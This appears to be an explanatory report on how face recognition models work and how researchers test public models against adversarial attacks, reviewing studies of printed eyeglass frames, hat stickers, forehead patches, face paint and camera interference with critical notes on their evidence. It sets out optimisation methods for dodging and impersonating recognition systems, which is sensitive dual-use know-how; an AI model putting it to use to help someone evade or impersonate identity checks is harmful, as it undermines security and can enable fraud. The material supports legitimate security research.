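# Security testing of open-source face recognition models

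## How face recognition models work and why public ones are tested

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, photo libraries to group pictures, and police to search video for a suspect. Verification compares a face with one stored face, for example to check that it belongs to a phone's owner, while identification compares it with a whole collection to find out whose it is. Since the mid-2010s, most of this software has relied on neural networks trained on large sets of photographs.

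Anyone can download several of these networks with their weights, the millions of numbers set during training. In this report, a public model is any face recognition model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence allows. Security researchers use public models to find out how face recognition can go wrong, and their results matter to companies that sell the technology, people who want to avoid it, and impostors. How far these results apply to a bank's app or an airport gate is less clear and depends on details of how the software works.

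### From photograph to decision

*Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2018) describes how a face login works. The system takes a photo of the user and crops out the largest face. It then locates the eyes and mouth and moves the face to a fixed position, a step called alignment. A neural network turns the aligned picture into a list of numbers, called the embedding, which the system stores as the user's template. At each later login, the system computes an embedding from a new photo in the same way and lets the user in if it is similar enough to the template.

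The matcher is the part that computes and compares embeddings. A separate component, liveness detection, checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. The standards call it presentation attack detection.

Davis King's free software library dlib includes a short example program, *dnn_face_recognition_ex.cpp*, that runs the whole face recognition sequence. A detector finds each face, and a second model marks five points on it. The program then rotates, centres and scales the face to 150 by 150 pixels, and a neural network turns those pixels into 128 numbers. The default model of InsightFace, an open-source face analysis project with an associated business, produces 512 numbers.

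Face embeddings carry information in the distances between them. Training places embeddings of the same person's photos close together and those of different people's photos far apart. The individual numbers in an embedding don't correspond to features a person could name, such as the width of a nose. The model can also distinguish people who weren't in its training data. King kept everyone in his test set out of the training data, and in the comments under dlib's *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017), he told users they didn't need to retrain the model to recognise new people.

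The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

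Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. Anna's template is (2, 1, 2), and a new photo of her gives (1, 2, 2). Both have length 3, because their squares add up to 9. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. A photo of Berta gives (2, −2, 1), also of length 3, and its similarity to Anna's template is (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44. If Anna's phone declares two faces the same person when their similarity is above a match threshold of 0.6, it accepts Anna's photo and rejects Berta's. A threshold of 0.4 would accept both, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject both.

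The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some invented scores can illustrate the trade-off between the two rates. Ten comparisons of the same person score 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.89, and ten comparisons of different people score −0.08, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.52.

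| Match threshold | Different people accepted | FMR | Same person rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the two sets of scores overlap. Which error is more acceptable depends on the application. Identification needs a much lower FMR than verification because it compares each face with a whole collection, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. At an FMR of 0.1%, comparing one face with 10,000 strangers produces about ten false matches.

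Face recognition programs use different match thresholds and different scales. InsightFace's web demo declares a match above a score of 0.2, according to Sadman, Hasan and colleagues in *Vulnerability of Open-source Face Recognition Systems to Blackbox Attacks*. The dlib program measures straight-line (Euclidean) distance and declares a match below 0.6. One user told King that 0.45 worked better, and King agreed that different uses will probably benefit from different settings. Another user computed cosine similarities from dlib's embeddings and got values above 0.9 for different people. King replied that they should use Euclidean distance. The choice of measure can matter because dlib's network has no final step that sets the length of each embedding to 1. If it did, the squared distance would equal 2 − 2cos(a, b), and the two measures would rank every pair the same way.

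A raw score therefore means little to anyone who doesn't know the model. Careful testers fix the FMR and report the FNMR at that rate. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) tests how well matchers withstand interference with the camera, and gives the FNMR at FMRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The one commercial matcher in the study, VeriLook, has a built-in maximum FMR of 0.1%.

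An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve dodging or impersonation, is also only informative together with its threshold. Dodging means changing an image or appearance so that a person does not match their own photographs, and impersonation means changing it so that they match a chosen other person. A looser threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder.

### How training spreads faces apart

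Training arranges the embeddings by minimizing a quantity called the loss. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, uses a triplet loss. Each training step takes two photos of one person and one of somebody else, then moves the embeddings of the matching pair closer together and the third farther away. King describes his loss for dlib as an attempt to project each identity into its own non-overlapping ball of radius 0.6.

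Many newer models use a margin loss. Three of the six public models that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested use ArcFace (2019), the best-known one. ArcFace treats training as a classification problem, identifying which of the many thousands of people in the training set a photo shows. Each person has a reference direction, which training adjusts along with the network. The score for a person is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and that person's direction.

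In ordinary classification, training changes the model little once the right person's score is well above the others. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding a fixed margin m to the right person's angle θ, so the score becomes cos(θ + m). If θ is 40° and m is 0.5 radians (about 29°), the right person's score falls from 0.77 to 0.36, and only a smaller angle can raise it again. Over millions of photos, this penalty pulls each person's embeddings into a narrow cone and separates the cones from each other. Because training uses angles, cosine similarity is also the natural score for comparing embeddings afterwards.

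Those gaps help with ordinary photographs. The loss contains nothing about pictures that somebody has altered on purpose.

### The basic adversarial problem

If x is a photo's grid of pixel values, f is the network and t is a stored template, the similarity score is s(x) = cos(f(x), t). A tester looks for a change δ to the pixels. In dodging, t is the person's own template and s(x + δ) must fall below the match threshold. In impersonation, t is someone else's template and s(x + δ) must rise above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues write both conditions in terms of distance, so their inequalities are reversed.

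Without a limit on δ, the problem is trivial, since the tester could replace the whole picture with a photo of the victim. The usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε (|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i), so that a person sees the same face in both pictures.

The gradient makes such a δ easy to find. It gives, for each pixel value, the amount gᵢ by which the score moves per unit of change in that value. For small changes

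s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

and the largest increase within the limit comes from adding ε wherever gᵢ is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Dodging uses the opposite signs. The approximation holds only close to x, so in practice testers take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and keep δ within the limit.

An invisible change can be enough because each pixel value shifts the score only slightly, but all the shifts are in the same direction and add up. A colour picture of 150 by 150 pixels holds 67,500 values. If they run from 0 to 1, ε is 2/255 (two brightness steps out of 255) and the average size of gᵢ is 0.001, the score rises by roughly 0.0078 × 67,500 × 0.001, or 0.53. That would lift Berta from 0.44 to well above every threshold in the table. This estimate is crude, because the score will not keep rising in a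 straight line.

Computing the gradient requires the model's architecture and weights. In a white-box test, the tester has both. In a black-box test, the tester has only the system's outputs, or nothing at all. A black-box tester can still use gradients by developing a picture on a surrogate model, which the tester has and uses in place of the target, and then trying the finished picture on the target. If the picture also works on the target, researchers call this transfer.

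White-box and black-box describe the access a tester assumes, so the same model can be tested either way. Sadman and colleagues ran black-box tests on InsightFace, whose weights are public, by feeding it altered pictures and reading the scores. Zhou and colleagues assumed white-box access even when attacking finished applications, reasoning that developers build them from public models.

The attacker also has to get the altered picture into the system. A presentation attack shows the camera an artefact such as a print, a screen or a mask in place of a live face. An injection attack feeds the system a digital image or video that did not come from its camera. Sadman and colleagues note that for injection, the attacker must either intercept the video feed or find a system that accepts video from the user's own device. An attacker who can do neither has no direct use for pixel-by-pixel changes,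 as Zhou and colleagues point out, and needs a change that a camera can pick up from a real face.

An attack can also succeed before the matcher compares any faces. If the landmark step finds no face, there is no embedding to compare, and the person evades the system. On presentation attacks, Fitzsimmons and Czajka observe that many current models accept faces rephotographed from a computer screen, because a separate model usually detects such copies. A matcher that accepts a print may therefore be working as designed.

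### The public models that recur

VGG-Face is the oldest of the models that appear repeatedly in this research. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced it at Oxford in 2015 in *Deep Face Recognition*, with a training set of 2.6 million images of about 2,600 people. The model is large, with almost 135 million weights, and Idiap's *VGG16* documentation lists its accuracy as 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of paired photographs. chi0tzp's *PyVGGFace*, a version for a newer software framework, limits the models to non-commercial research. Oxford University Innovation, the university's technology-transfer company, offers further information on its *VGG-Face* page to anyone interested in the technology.

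Adam Harvey (2021), in *VGG Face*, describes how the Oxford group collected the photographs for VGG-Face. The group took names from a list of celebrities on the Internet Movie Database, searched for them on Google Images and had people sort the results. Apparently none of the 2,622 people in the final set consented. The dataset's licence limits the images to non-commercial use, although many of them are copyrighted pictures from stock photo agencies.

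OpenFace, a Carnegie Mellon University project of the mid-2010s, was trained on two public collections, FaceScrub and CASIA-WebFace, as the tutorial notebook *face recognition.ipynb* explains. Google published the method behind FaceNet but did not release the weights, so the versions people download are re-implementations, such as the one by the programmer David Sandberg. An attack on "FaceNet" in a paper usually targets one of these re-implementations. Google's original model was trained on about 200 million images of about 8 million people, far more than any of the public sets named here contain.

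King released dlib's model, a network with 29 convolutional layers, in February 2017. He trained it in roughly a day on one graphics card, using about 3 million images of 7,485 people's faces. About half of the images came from the VGG-Face collection and FaceScrub, and King scraped many of the rest from the internet. He placed the model in the public domain, free for any use. The VGG-Face model was trained partly on the same photographs, but its terms restrict its use. The makers of these models have decided for themselves whether a dataset's terms also apply to weights trained on it, and they have reached different answers.

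InsightFace publishes its code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but limits its trained models to non-commercial research. Calling it "open source" is therefore accurate for the code but misleading for the models' weights, which are what attackers and testers work on. The default model pack, buffalo_l, contains a 50-layer recognition network trained on WebFace600K. Another pack, antelopev2, contains a 100-layer network trained on Glint360K. Both were on the project's list by early 2022, and neither takes up more than 407 megabytes.

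The maker's own list is the better source for details about these packs, because even specialists mix them up. Fitzsimmons and Czajka, for example, describe antelopev2 as a vision transformer (a different kind of network) from 2024 and name another training set for buffalo_l.

All of these models are nearly perfect on LFW, with scores of 99.38% for dlib, 99.83% for buffalo_l and 99.70% for buffalo_s, a much smaller InsightFace pack. The two packs differ far more on a harder multi-ethnic test, where InsightFace reports overall scores of 91.25 for buffalo_l and 71.87 for buffalo_s. Buffalo_l scores 94.70 on Caucasian faces but 74.96 on East Asian faces. After a user reported poor results on a set of 200 people with young African-American faces, King conceded that the data he used to train dlib's model over-represents white men. An attack's success rate can therefore depend on whose faces are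 in the test. If a model is bad at telling apart people in one group, impersonation within that group starts from a higher similarity score.

### Why researchers pick them

Testers use public models mainly because having the weights on their own machine lets them compute the gradient exactly and as often as they like. They can also trace a failure back to its cause. Fitzsimmons and Czajka list a loss, a network type and a training set for each of their six public models, but for VeriLook those entries read "Proprietary", so if it does better or worse than the others, an outsider can only guess why.

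A search for a good δ may take hundreds of evaluations for each picture. The operator of a remote service can charge for these, cap them, or forbid attacks in its terms of use. A local model has no such operator, though its licence still applies. A research-only licence suits an academic tester, but it may not cover a company that wants to test its own product on InsightFace's free weights.

Public models also make experiments easier to repeat, because a weights file stays the same. An online service can change overnight, and outsiders then can't rerun earlier experiments. Sadman and colleagues link to the exact revision of the InsightFace demo they used, so readers can go back to the same code.

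However, the result depends on more than the weights. dlib reaches its 99.38% only when it averages the embeddings of 100 slightly shifted, zoomed and mirrored copies of each face. With a single copy it scores 99.13%, according to the comments in dlib's example program. The order of the colour channels, the alignment step and the distance measure also affect the score, and users in King's comment section had trouble with more than one of these. Two papers that attack "the dlib model" may therefore have attacked slightly different systems.

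### Do products use public models?

The last reason researchers give for testing public models is that a flaw in one is also a flaw in the products built on it. Zhou and colleagues write that application developers rarely train models themselves, arguing that they lack the labelled data and expertise. Instead, developers tend to embed well-known models with their weights or buy models from specialists. Sadman and colleagues open by stating that commercial applications use open-source face recognition models, without naming one. The argument about developers' incentives is plausible but would be stronger with examples.

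Several software projects and companies use or support public face recognition models. Immich, a photo library that people host on their own servers, has its own copy of the face detection and recognition models from InsightFace's default pack, called *buffalo_l*. The Python library face_recognition (2017) uses models from dlib. The *face detect gguf* packs make three of InsightFace's models available in LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. *VGGFace Models*, a developer guide from the chip maker MediaTek, includes instructions for converting the Oxford weights. This suggests that MediaTek expects some customers to want them, but doesn't show that any device ships with them.

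The licences, however, give developers who read them a reason to avoid the models that are most convenient for researchers to test. Nobody knows how many developers do not read them. In the forum thread *Face recognition without using Insightface models?* a developer asks for alternatives because the research-only terms rule out a commercial product. In *Unfortunately, this is non commercial usage only and cannot be Apache 2.0*, ostris raised the same objection to an image generator that relied on InsightFace. The generator's makers agreed and said they planned to train on face encoders with commercial licences. The packs for LocalAI include one such alternative, OpenCV's SFace, alongside the restricted models.

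Some public models are also licensed for commercial use, which strengthens the researchers' case for testing them. InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* advertises commercial rights to buffalo_l, antelopev2 and the other packs. A customer who buys these rights may run the same weights that a student can download for free. A white-box test on the student's laptop would then apply directly to the matcher in the customer's product, though not to the threshold or to any liveness detection around it. The page describes a fintech team "evaluating" models and an access control provider "exploring" deployment, which it labels as anonymised scenarios derived from typical engagements. These scenarios are evidence of interest in the models, but they do not establish that any particular bank or lock runs one.

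GitHub stars and download counts don't reliably show how widely face recognition software is used, because a star takes one click and a single automated build system can download a package thousands of times. InsightFace had about 17,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when Sadman and colleagues wrote. It now claims over 30,000, and more than 20.5 million downloads of its Python package. The star count looks about right, since Albumentations, in a listing of public code projects, gives 29,877 stars for a project whose description matches InsightFace's.

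Photo software and developer tools therefore reuse public models, but none of these sources names a bank, border agency or phone maker that runs one, so reuse by those organizations remains an assumption.

There are also reasons to doubt it for high-security systems. InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing* offers proprietary models "with higher accuracy than open-source variants", and in its advice to enterprise buyers InsightFace mentions private variants tuned to perform well across ethnic groups. A vendor that trains its own model on its own photographs will get different embeddings from those of any public model, and a δ that follows one model's gradient may have no effect on another model.

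Closed and open-source systems also differ in the safeguards around the matcher. VeriLook follows the second level of the international standard for presentation attack detection, according to Fitzsimmons and Czajka, and it does not let the operator choose a false match rate (FMR) above 0.1%. The InsightFace demo that Sadman and colleagues tested came with no liveness detection and a default threshold of 0.2. A picture that fools the demo has passed one check, but at a border gate it might face several, with an officer watching. An outsider can attack a closed matcher either by sending it pictures and studying the results, or by building the attack on a public surrogate model and testing whether it also works on the closed one.

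## Printed glasses, stickers and camera interference

Printing, room lighting, the camera lens and the alignment step each slightly alter a pattern worn on glasses or a hat before it reaches the network. Since 2016, researchers have used public models to look for patterns that still work after these changes.

### Eyeglass frames

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits the first physical attack on face recognition models to Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who described it in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They worked with three networks. The first was VGG-Face as Oxford released it, which classifies each photo as one of 2,622 celebrities. The researchers weren't among those celebrities, so they couldn't test their own faces on it. They made the other two networks by keeping most of VGG-Face's layers and training a new final stage. One network covered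 ten people (five from their laboratory and five celebrities), and the other covered 143 (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). Both named the right person in about 97% of test photos.

These networks all give a probability to each person on a fixed list and identify the face as the most probable one, whereas a phone login compares an embedding with a template. Dodging succeeds if the network identifies the attacker as anyone else on the list, and impersonation succeeds if it identifies the attacker as the chosen target. On the ten-person list, an impersonator only needs the target to be more probable than the other nine people, which is a weaker requirement than reaching a match threshold that keeps strangers out.

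Sharif and colleagues first tested their attacks digitally. When they changed the whole face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, and the average pixel changed by only 1.7 brightness steps. They then measured the error introduced by printing and scanning a pattern. It averaged 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the change meant to fool the network. An invisible pattern would therefore be lost in the printer's noise, even if it could be printed on a face.

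So they stopped trying to make the pattern invisible and tried to make it look normal. They confined the change to a pair of thick eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. In the notation of the basic adversarial problem, this removes the limit ε on each pixel and requires δ to be zero outside the frames. The restriction barely reduced the attack's success in digital tests. Dodging still succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation always succeeded on the two smaller lists and in 91.67% of attempts on the full list of celebrities.

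For frames that somebody would actually wear, the researchers looked for the δ that minimizes

Σₓ L(f(x + δ), t) + κ₁ TV(δ) + κ₂ NPS(δ)

where L is a loss that is small when the network f names the target t, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of the other two terms. For dodging, the first term rewards any answer other than the wearer's own name.

The sum runs over a set of photos x of the wearer, because a δ fitted to only one photo may fail on others. The researchers also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at every step, since glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time.

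TV is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(δ) = Σ √((δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A smooth pattern has low total variation. Smoothness helps because cameras don't accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels. A camera a few steps away might record a fine black and white checkerboard as plain grey. Smooth patches of colour also look more like ordinary decoration.

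A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can, and the non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pixel is from those colours. For a pixel of colour p, the score is the product of its distances |p − q| to a set of printable colours q. The score is zero if p equals any one of them, and a pixel needs to be close to only one to score low. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the researchers requested whichever colour came out closest to the one they wanted.

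The three people who wore the finished frames were all authors of the paper. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly between photos. Each session produced 30 to 50 photos. In the last column of the table, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability exceeds 0.85 for the shorter list or 0.90 for the longer one.

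| List | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% for wearer C came from a second attempt, with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. None of his photos with the standard frames fooled the ten-person network. Sharif and colleagues suspect the network associated glasses with him, because he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photos.

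The success of impersonation varied widely with the pairing of attacker and target. In two of the six pairings, it worked in about one photo in six, which Sharif and colleagues argue may be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. But the success rate for both pairings fell to zero when the networks required a minimum probability to accept a match, and a door's operator would probably set one. The study's minimums were not severe, since the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photos.

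The study also lacks a control. The wearers had no printed frames on in the comparison photos, and nobody wore frames with a random pattern, so some of the dodging may be due to brightly patterned glasses of any kind. This is plausible because when the same researchers tried randomly coloured glasses in a digital test on Face++, a commercial service, several photos dodged recognition immediately.

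The system also had no liveness detection. A check that looks for prints and screens might let the wearer through, because the wearer is a live person, but the experiment didn't test this. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the frames are inconspicuous, since they didn't ask any bystanders.

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), by the same team, reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. This time, a second neural network trained on real eyeglass designs generated the patterns. The 2022 survey describes an added step that adjusts the frames' colours for changes in brightness, which the windowless room had prevented in the first study.

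### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, replaced the glasses with a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. Their target was a 100-layer ArcFace model from InsightFace's public collection, and they had full access to its weights. The study is about dodging only. Because this model compares embeddings, they could minimize the similarity score itself:

cos(f(x′), a) + λ TV(δ)

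Here x′ is the photo with the sticker δ in place, and a is the embedding of an ordinary photo of the wearer. They left out the printability score because it made no difference in their experiments.

A paper sticker on a hat curves around the head and tilts with it. Komkov and Petiushko simulated this by bending the flat rectangle into a parabola without stretching it, then rotating it. They placed the result in a large photo of the face and shrank everything to the 112 by 112 pixels that the model takes. Shrinking blends each pixel with its neighbours, so pasting a small sticker onto an already small picture would have made the colours along its edges differ from those in a real photo.

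They also slightly varied the bend, tilt and position, and averaged the gradient over all the variants. This approach, called expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works well on average across the expected conditions, even if another pattern would work better in one of them. The shifting frames of 2016 rely on the same idea, and later designs extend it. PadvFace, which the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes, models colour errors, bending of the sticker and changes in light.

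Ten people aged 5 to 36 tried the stickers, each with their own design. For eight of them, the sticker lowered the similarity to their ordinary photo by more than 0.5 compared with a photo in the same hat without it. The other two were children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with. Only one person scored above 0.2 with the sticker on. The model nearly always found a closer match among 1,000 strangers than in the wearer's own photo.

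Komkov and Petiushko give no attack success rate because it would depend on the match threshold. For this model they cite thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, which correspond to FMRs from 10% to 0.1%. Nine of the ten final scores are below 0.328, so those nine people would have avoided recognition at any threshold in the range. That is a strong result, but each person's final score comes from a single full-face photo taken in even light.

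The bare hat is a better control than the glasses study had, because the hat covers the forehead in both photos. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the printed pattern from the effect of the paper. The researchers photographed everyone with a blank white sticker, but they used those photos only to work out the geometry and did not report the scores.

Four of the ten people then wore their stickers in eleven other conditions, eight with different head positions and three with different lighting. The stickers still lowered the scores, though by less. They worked best when the wearer leaned forward, and the score rose steadily as the wearer's head went up and less of the sticker was visible to the camera. Komkov and Petiushko call this test set "crucially small" and hesitate to draw a conclusion from it. They also write that larger accessories "can make you fully unrecognizable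 for surveillance cameras", but none of their experiments tested this.

The same stickers caused a smaller fall in similarity on other models from InsightFace's collection. These models have different architectures and training data, so the attack transfers to some extent. But the paper reports only the size of the fall, and without thresholds for those models, readers can't tell how many people would have evaded recognition.

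Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on patterns that people wear, including the glasses and the hat. The hat study had the largest sample, with ten people. Two papers, including Zhou and colleagues' paper on the infrared cap, tested on just one person each, and a third did not state a number. The wearers were often the researchers or their friends, and none of the papers discussed how they obtained consent. With so few people, Albert and colleagues argue, readers can't tell whether skin colour or skin texture affects an attack. Activists had approached several of the reviewers about using such techniques in dangerous situations. Someone hiding from a hostile government needs to know how often the pattern fails, and tests on a few colleagues can't establish that.

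### A forehead patch made from scores alone

Both of these attacks needed the gradient. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues made a forehead patch using only similarity scores from a surrogate ArcFace model, which they treated as a black box.

The search starts with a blank patch. At each step, the program generates a batch of random soft-edged ellipses, tries each one on the patch, and keeps the one that most reduces the wearer's similarity to their own photos. It occasionally restarts from a blank patch in case the current one can't be improved further, and it saves the best patch found so far. According to the abstract, this takes about 10,000 queries, but a graph in the paper shows a search of roughly 20,000. The result is a symmetrical grey pattern meant for anyone to wear, whereas the glasses and hat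 stickers were made for specific people.

In digital tests, the researchers pasted the patch onto LFW photos and counted how often the similarity fell below the match threshold. They then did the same with two simpler patches, a plain rectangle and a piece of someone else's forehead. The search did not use FaceNet or SphereFace, an older margin-loss model.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
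|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimized patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, almost all of the success comes from the search. On FaceNet, a piece of a stranger's forehead achieves 68.2%, and the search adds only 18 percentage points. The FaceNet result mostly shows that FaceNet is easy to disturb, though Kaznacheev and colleagues present it as evidence of strong transfer. The SphereFace result is better evidence of transfer, because the search adds 41 points there.

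They also tested which features of the patch matter. With colour, the success rate on ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 70.1%, and without symmetry it fell to 65.4%. A search that allows colour could still choose grey, so the likely explanation is that colour and asymmetry gave the program many more patterns to try, and it found worse ones. These drops therefore reflect the search more than face recognition. The strip just above the eyebrows accounts for most of the patch's effect, and the top adds little. Komkov and Petiushko had similarly noticed that their stickers worked better lower down and often seemed to show raised eyebrows.

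For the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. Each recorded one 60-second video in indoor light and another in daylight. The researchers compared the frames with a large collection of photos of strangers plus ten reference photos of each participant, and counted how often the system misidentified the participant. With LFW as the collection of strangers, ArcFace misidentified 63.4% of frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors, while FaceNet misidentified 92.0% and 96.0%. With CelebA, a larger set of celebrity photos, the rates were 66.6% indoors and 71.6% outdoors for ArcFace, and over 99% for FaceNet.

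The videos are clearly better than a single photo per person, but the paper doesn't report how often the same people are misidentified without the patch. Someone who starts far from the camera has a small, blurry face in the early frames, and a weak model choosing among thousands of strangers will get some of those frames wrong even without the patch. FaceNet's 99% could be due mostly to the patch or partly to the distance. The large number of frames also doesn't make up for the small number of people, because frames of one person in the same light are very similar.

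In their limitations section, Kaznacheev and colleagues say the physical test took place under "controlled indoor conditions", although their own table includes outdoor results. They also concede that the patch is conspicuous and that people would probably notice it in many secure settings. They did not test any commercial system or liveness detection.

### What is lost between the screen and the face

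Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, provide the control that the other studies lack. They used public models to optimize face-paint patterns of stripes and chevrons, again with one design for everybody. They then took 1,120 photos of 20 people with no paint, with a random pattern and with two optimized patterns, in five poses and at two distances.

Before painting anyone, the researchers used an image generator to add the patterns to existing photos. The table shows how often each model still recognised the same person in two photos. The last two columns give the results for the strongest pattern, first in the generated pictures and then in real paint.

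| Model | No paint | Random pattern, real | Best pattern, generated | Best pattern, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| 50-layer InsightFace network | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| 100-layer InsightFace network | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace (a vision transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
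| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The best pattern defeated the 100-layer network in almost nine out of ten comparisons in the generated pictures, but in one out of twenty on real faces. Part of this gap comes from the photos rather than the paint. The generated pictures started from LFW photos, while the participants posed for high-quality photos in even light, which makes recognition easier and dodging harder. On real faces, the optimized pattern still did much better than the random one against both versions of FaceNet, but it had little advantage against the larger networks.

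A random pattern does so little because some of its pixels raise the score and others lower it, so their effects largely cancel out. In the earlier example of a picture with 67,500 pixel values, a change with the right sign at every pixel moved the score by about 0.53. With random signs, the typical total is smaller by a factor of √67,500, or about 260, so the score moves by only about 0.002. Face paint changes the picture far more than this estimate assumes, and it also hides features, but the estimate explains why a pattern's strength depends mostly on its exact arrangement. Printing and wearing a pattern disturb that arrangement.

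Several participants told the researchers that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimized pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use a very strict match threshold, so even a moderate fall in similarity can prevent a match. This explanation is plausible, but they don't say how many participants had the problem or whether the random pattern also caused it.

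An attacker can also show the pattern on a screen instead of printing it. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers hold a phone displaying a pattern near their mouths, in front of a commercial face recognition camera. They argued that smoothness matters less on a screen, and made one set of patterns with the total variation term and another without it. The smooth patterns dodged recognition in 56% of trials and the others in 48%. With five people, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the total variation term is unnecessary. The pattern still passes through the lens and the camera's own processing before it reaches the network. Patterns from three earlier methods dodged recognition in 24% to 28% of trials on the same camera.

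### Interference with the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka, at the University of Notre Dame, interfered with the camera rather than altering the face. They generated a radio-frequency field close to an unmodified Samsung phone. The field disrupted the timing of the circuit that reads out the image sensor, causing vertical bars of changing colour to move across the picture.

Every matcher that uses such a camera receives the damaged picture. If c is the camera, h the alignment step and fₖ the network in product k, then the embedding is

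eₖ = fₖ(h(c(scene)))

Printed glasses and stickers exploit a weakness in one particular face recognition model, so they work against other models only if the attack transfers. Camera interference changes the image before any model receives it, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, a gradient or any knowledge of the software. The interference may not affect recognition, however, because some networks can tolerate an image with bars across it.

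To measure this, the researchers showed pictures of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed them with the phone, once with interference and once without. They ran the eight-second clips through six public models and VeriLook. This table shows the FNMRs at an FMR of 0.1%.

| Matcher | FNMR without interference | FNMR with interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
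| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack succeeded on five of the seven matchers and can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) to 100%. The 100% result was for DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta. It was not trained specifically on faces, and few people would choose it to control access to a building.

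The increases for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet are too small to mean much. Without interference, VGG-Face had an FNMR of 5.2% at an FMR of 0.1% but 7.2% at an FMR of 1%. A looser threshold can't reject more of the same comparisons, so the difference must come from the random choice of frames or from an error, and it is nearly as large as the apparent effect of the interference. At an FMR of 1%, GhostFaceNet did slightly better with interference than without it. The thresholds are also unreliable. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs of different people, and 0.1% of that is about one pair, so the strictest threshold depends on one or two pairs of unusually similar faces.

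VeriLook failed on every frame of the clip for 11 of the 50 people, which accounts for its 22%. A step before the comparison, such as an image quality check, could produce this all-or-nothing pattern.

The two InsightFace models were unaffected. Both use the ArcFace loss, so Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend models trained with it as the best defence. GhostFaceNet also uses ArcFace but did worse, which they attribute to its small size. Size or training data could equally explain the InsightFace models' results, and seven matchers are too few to separate these causes.

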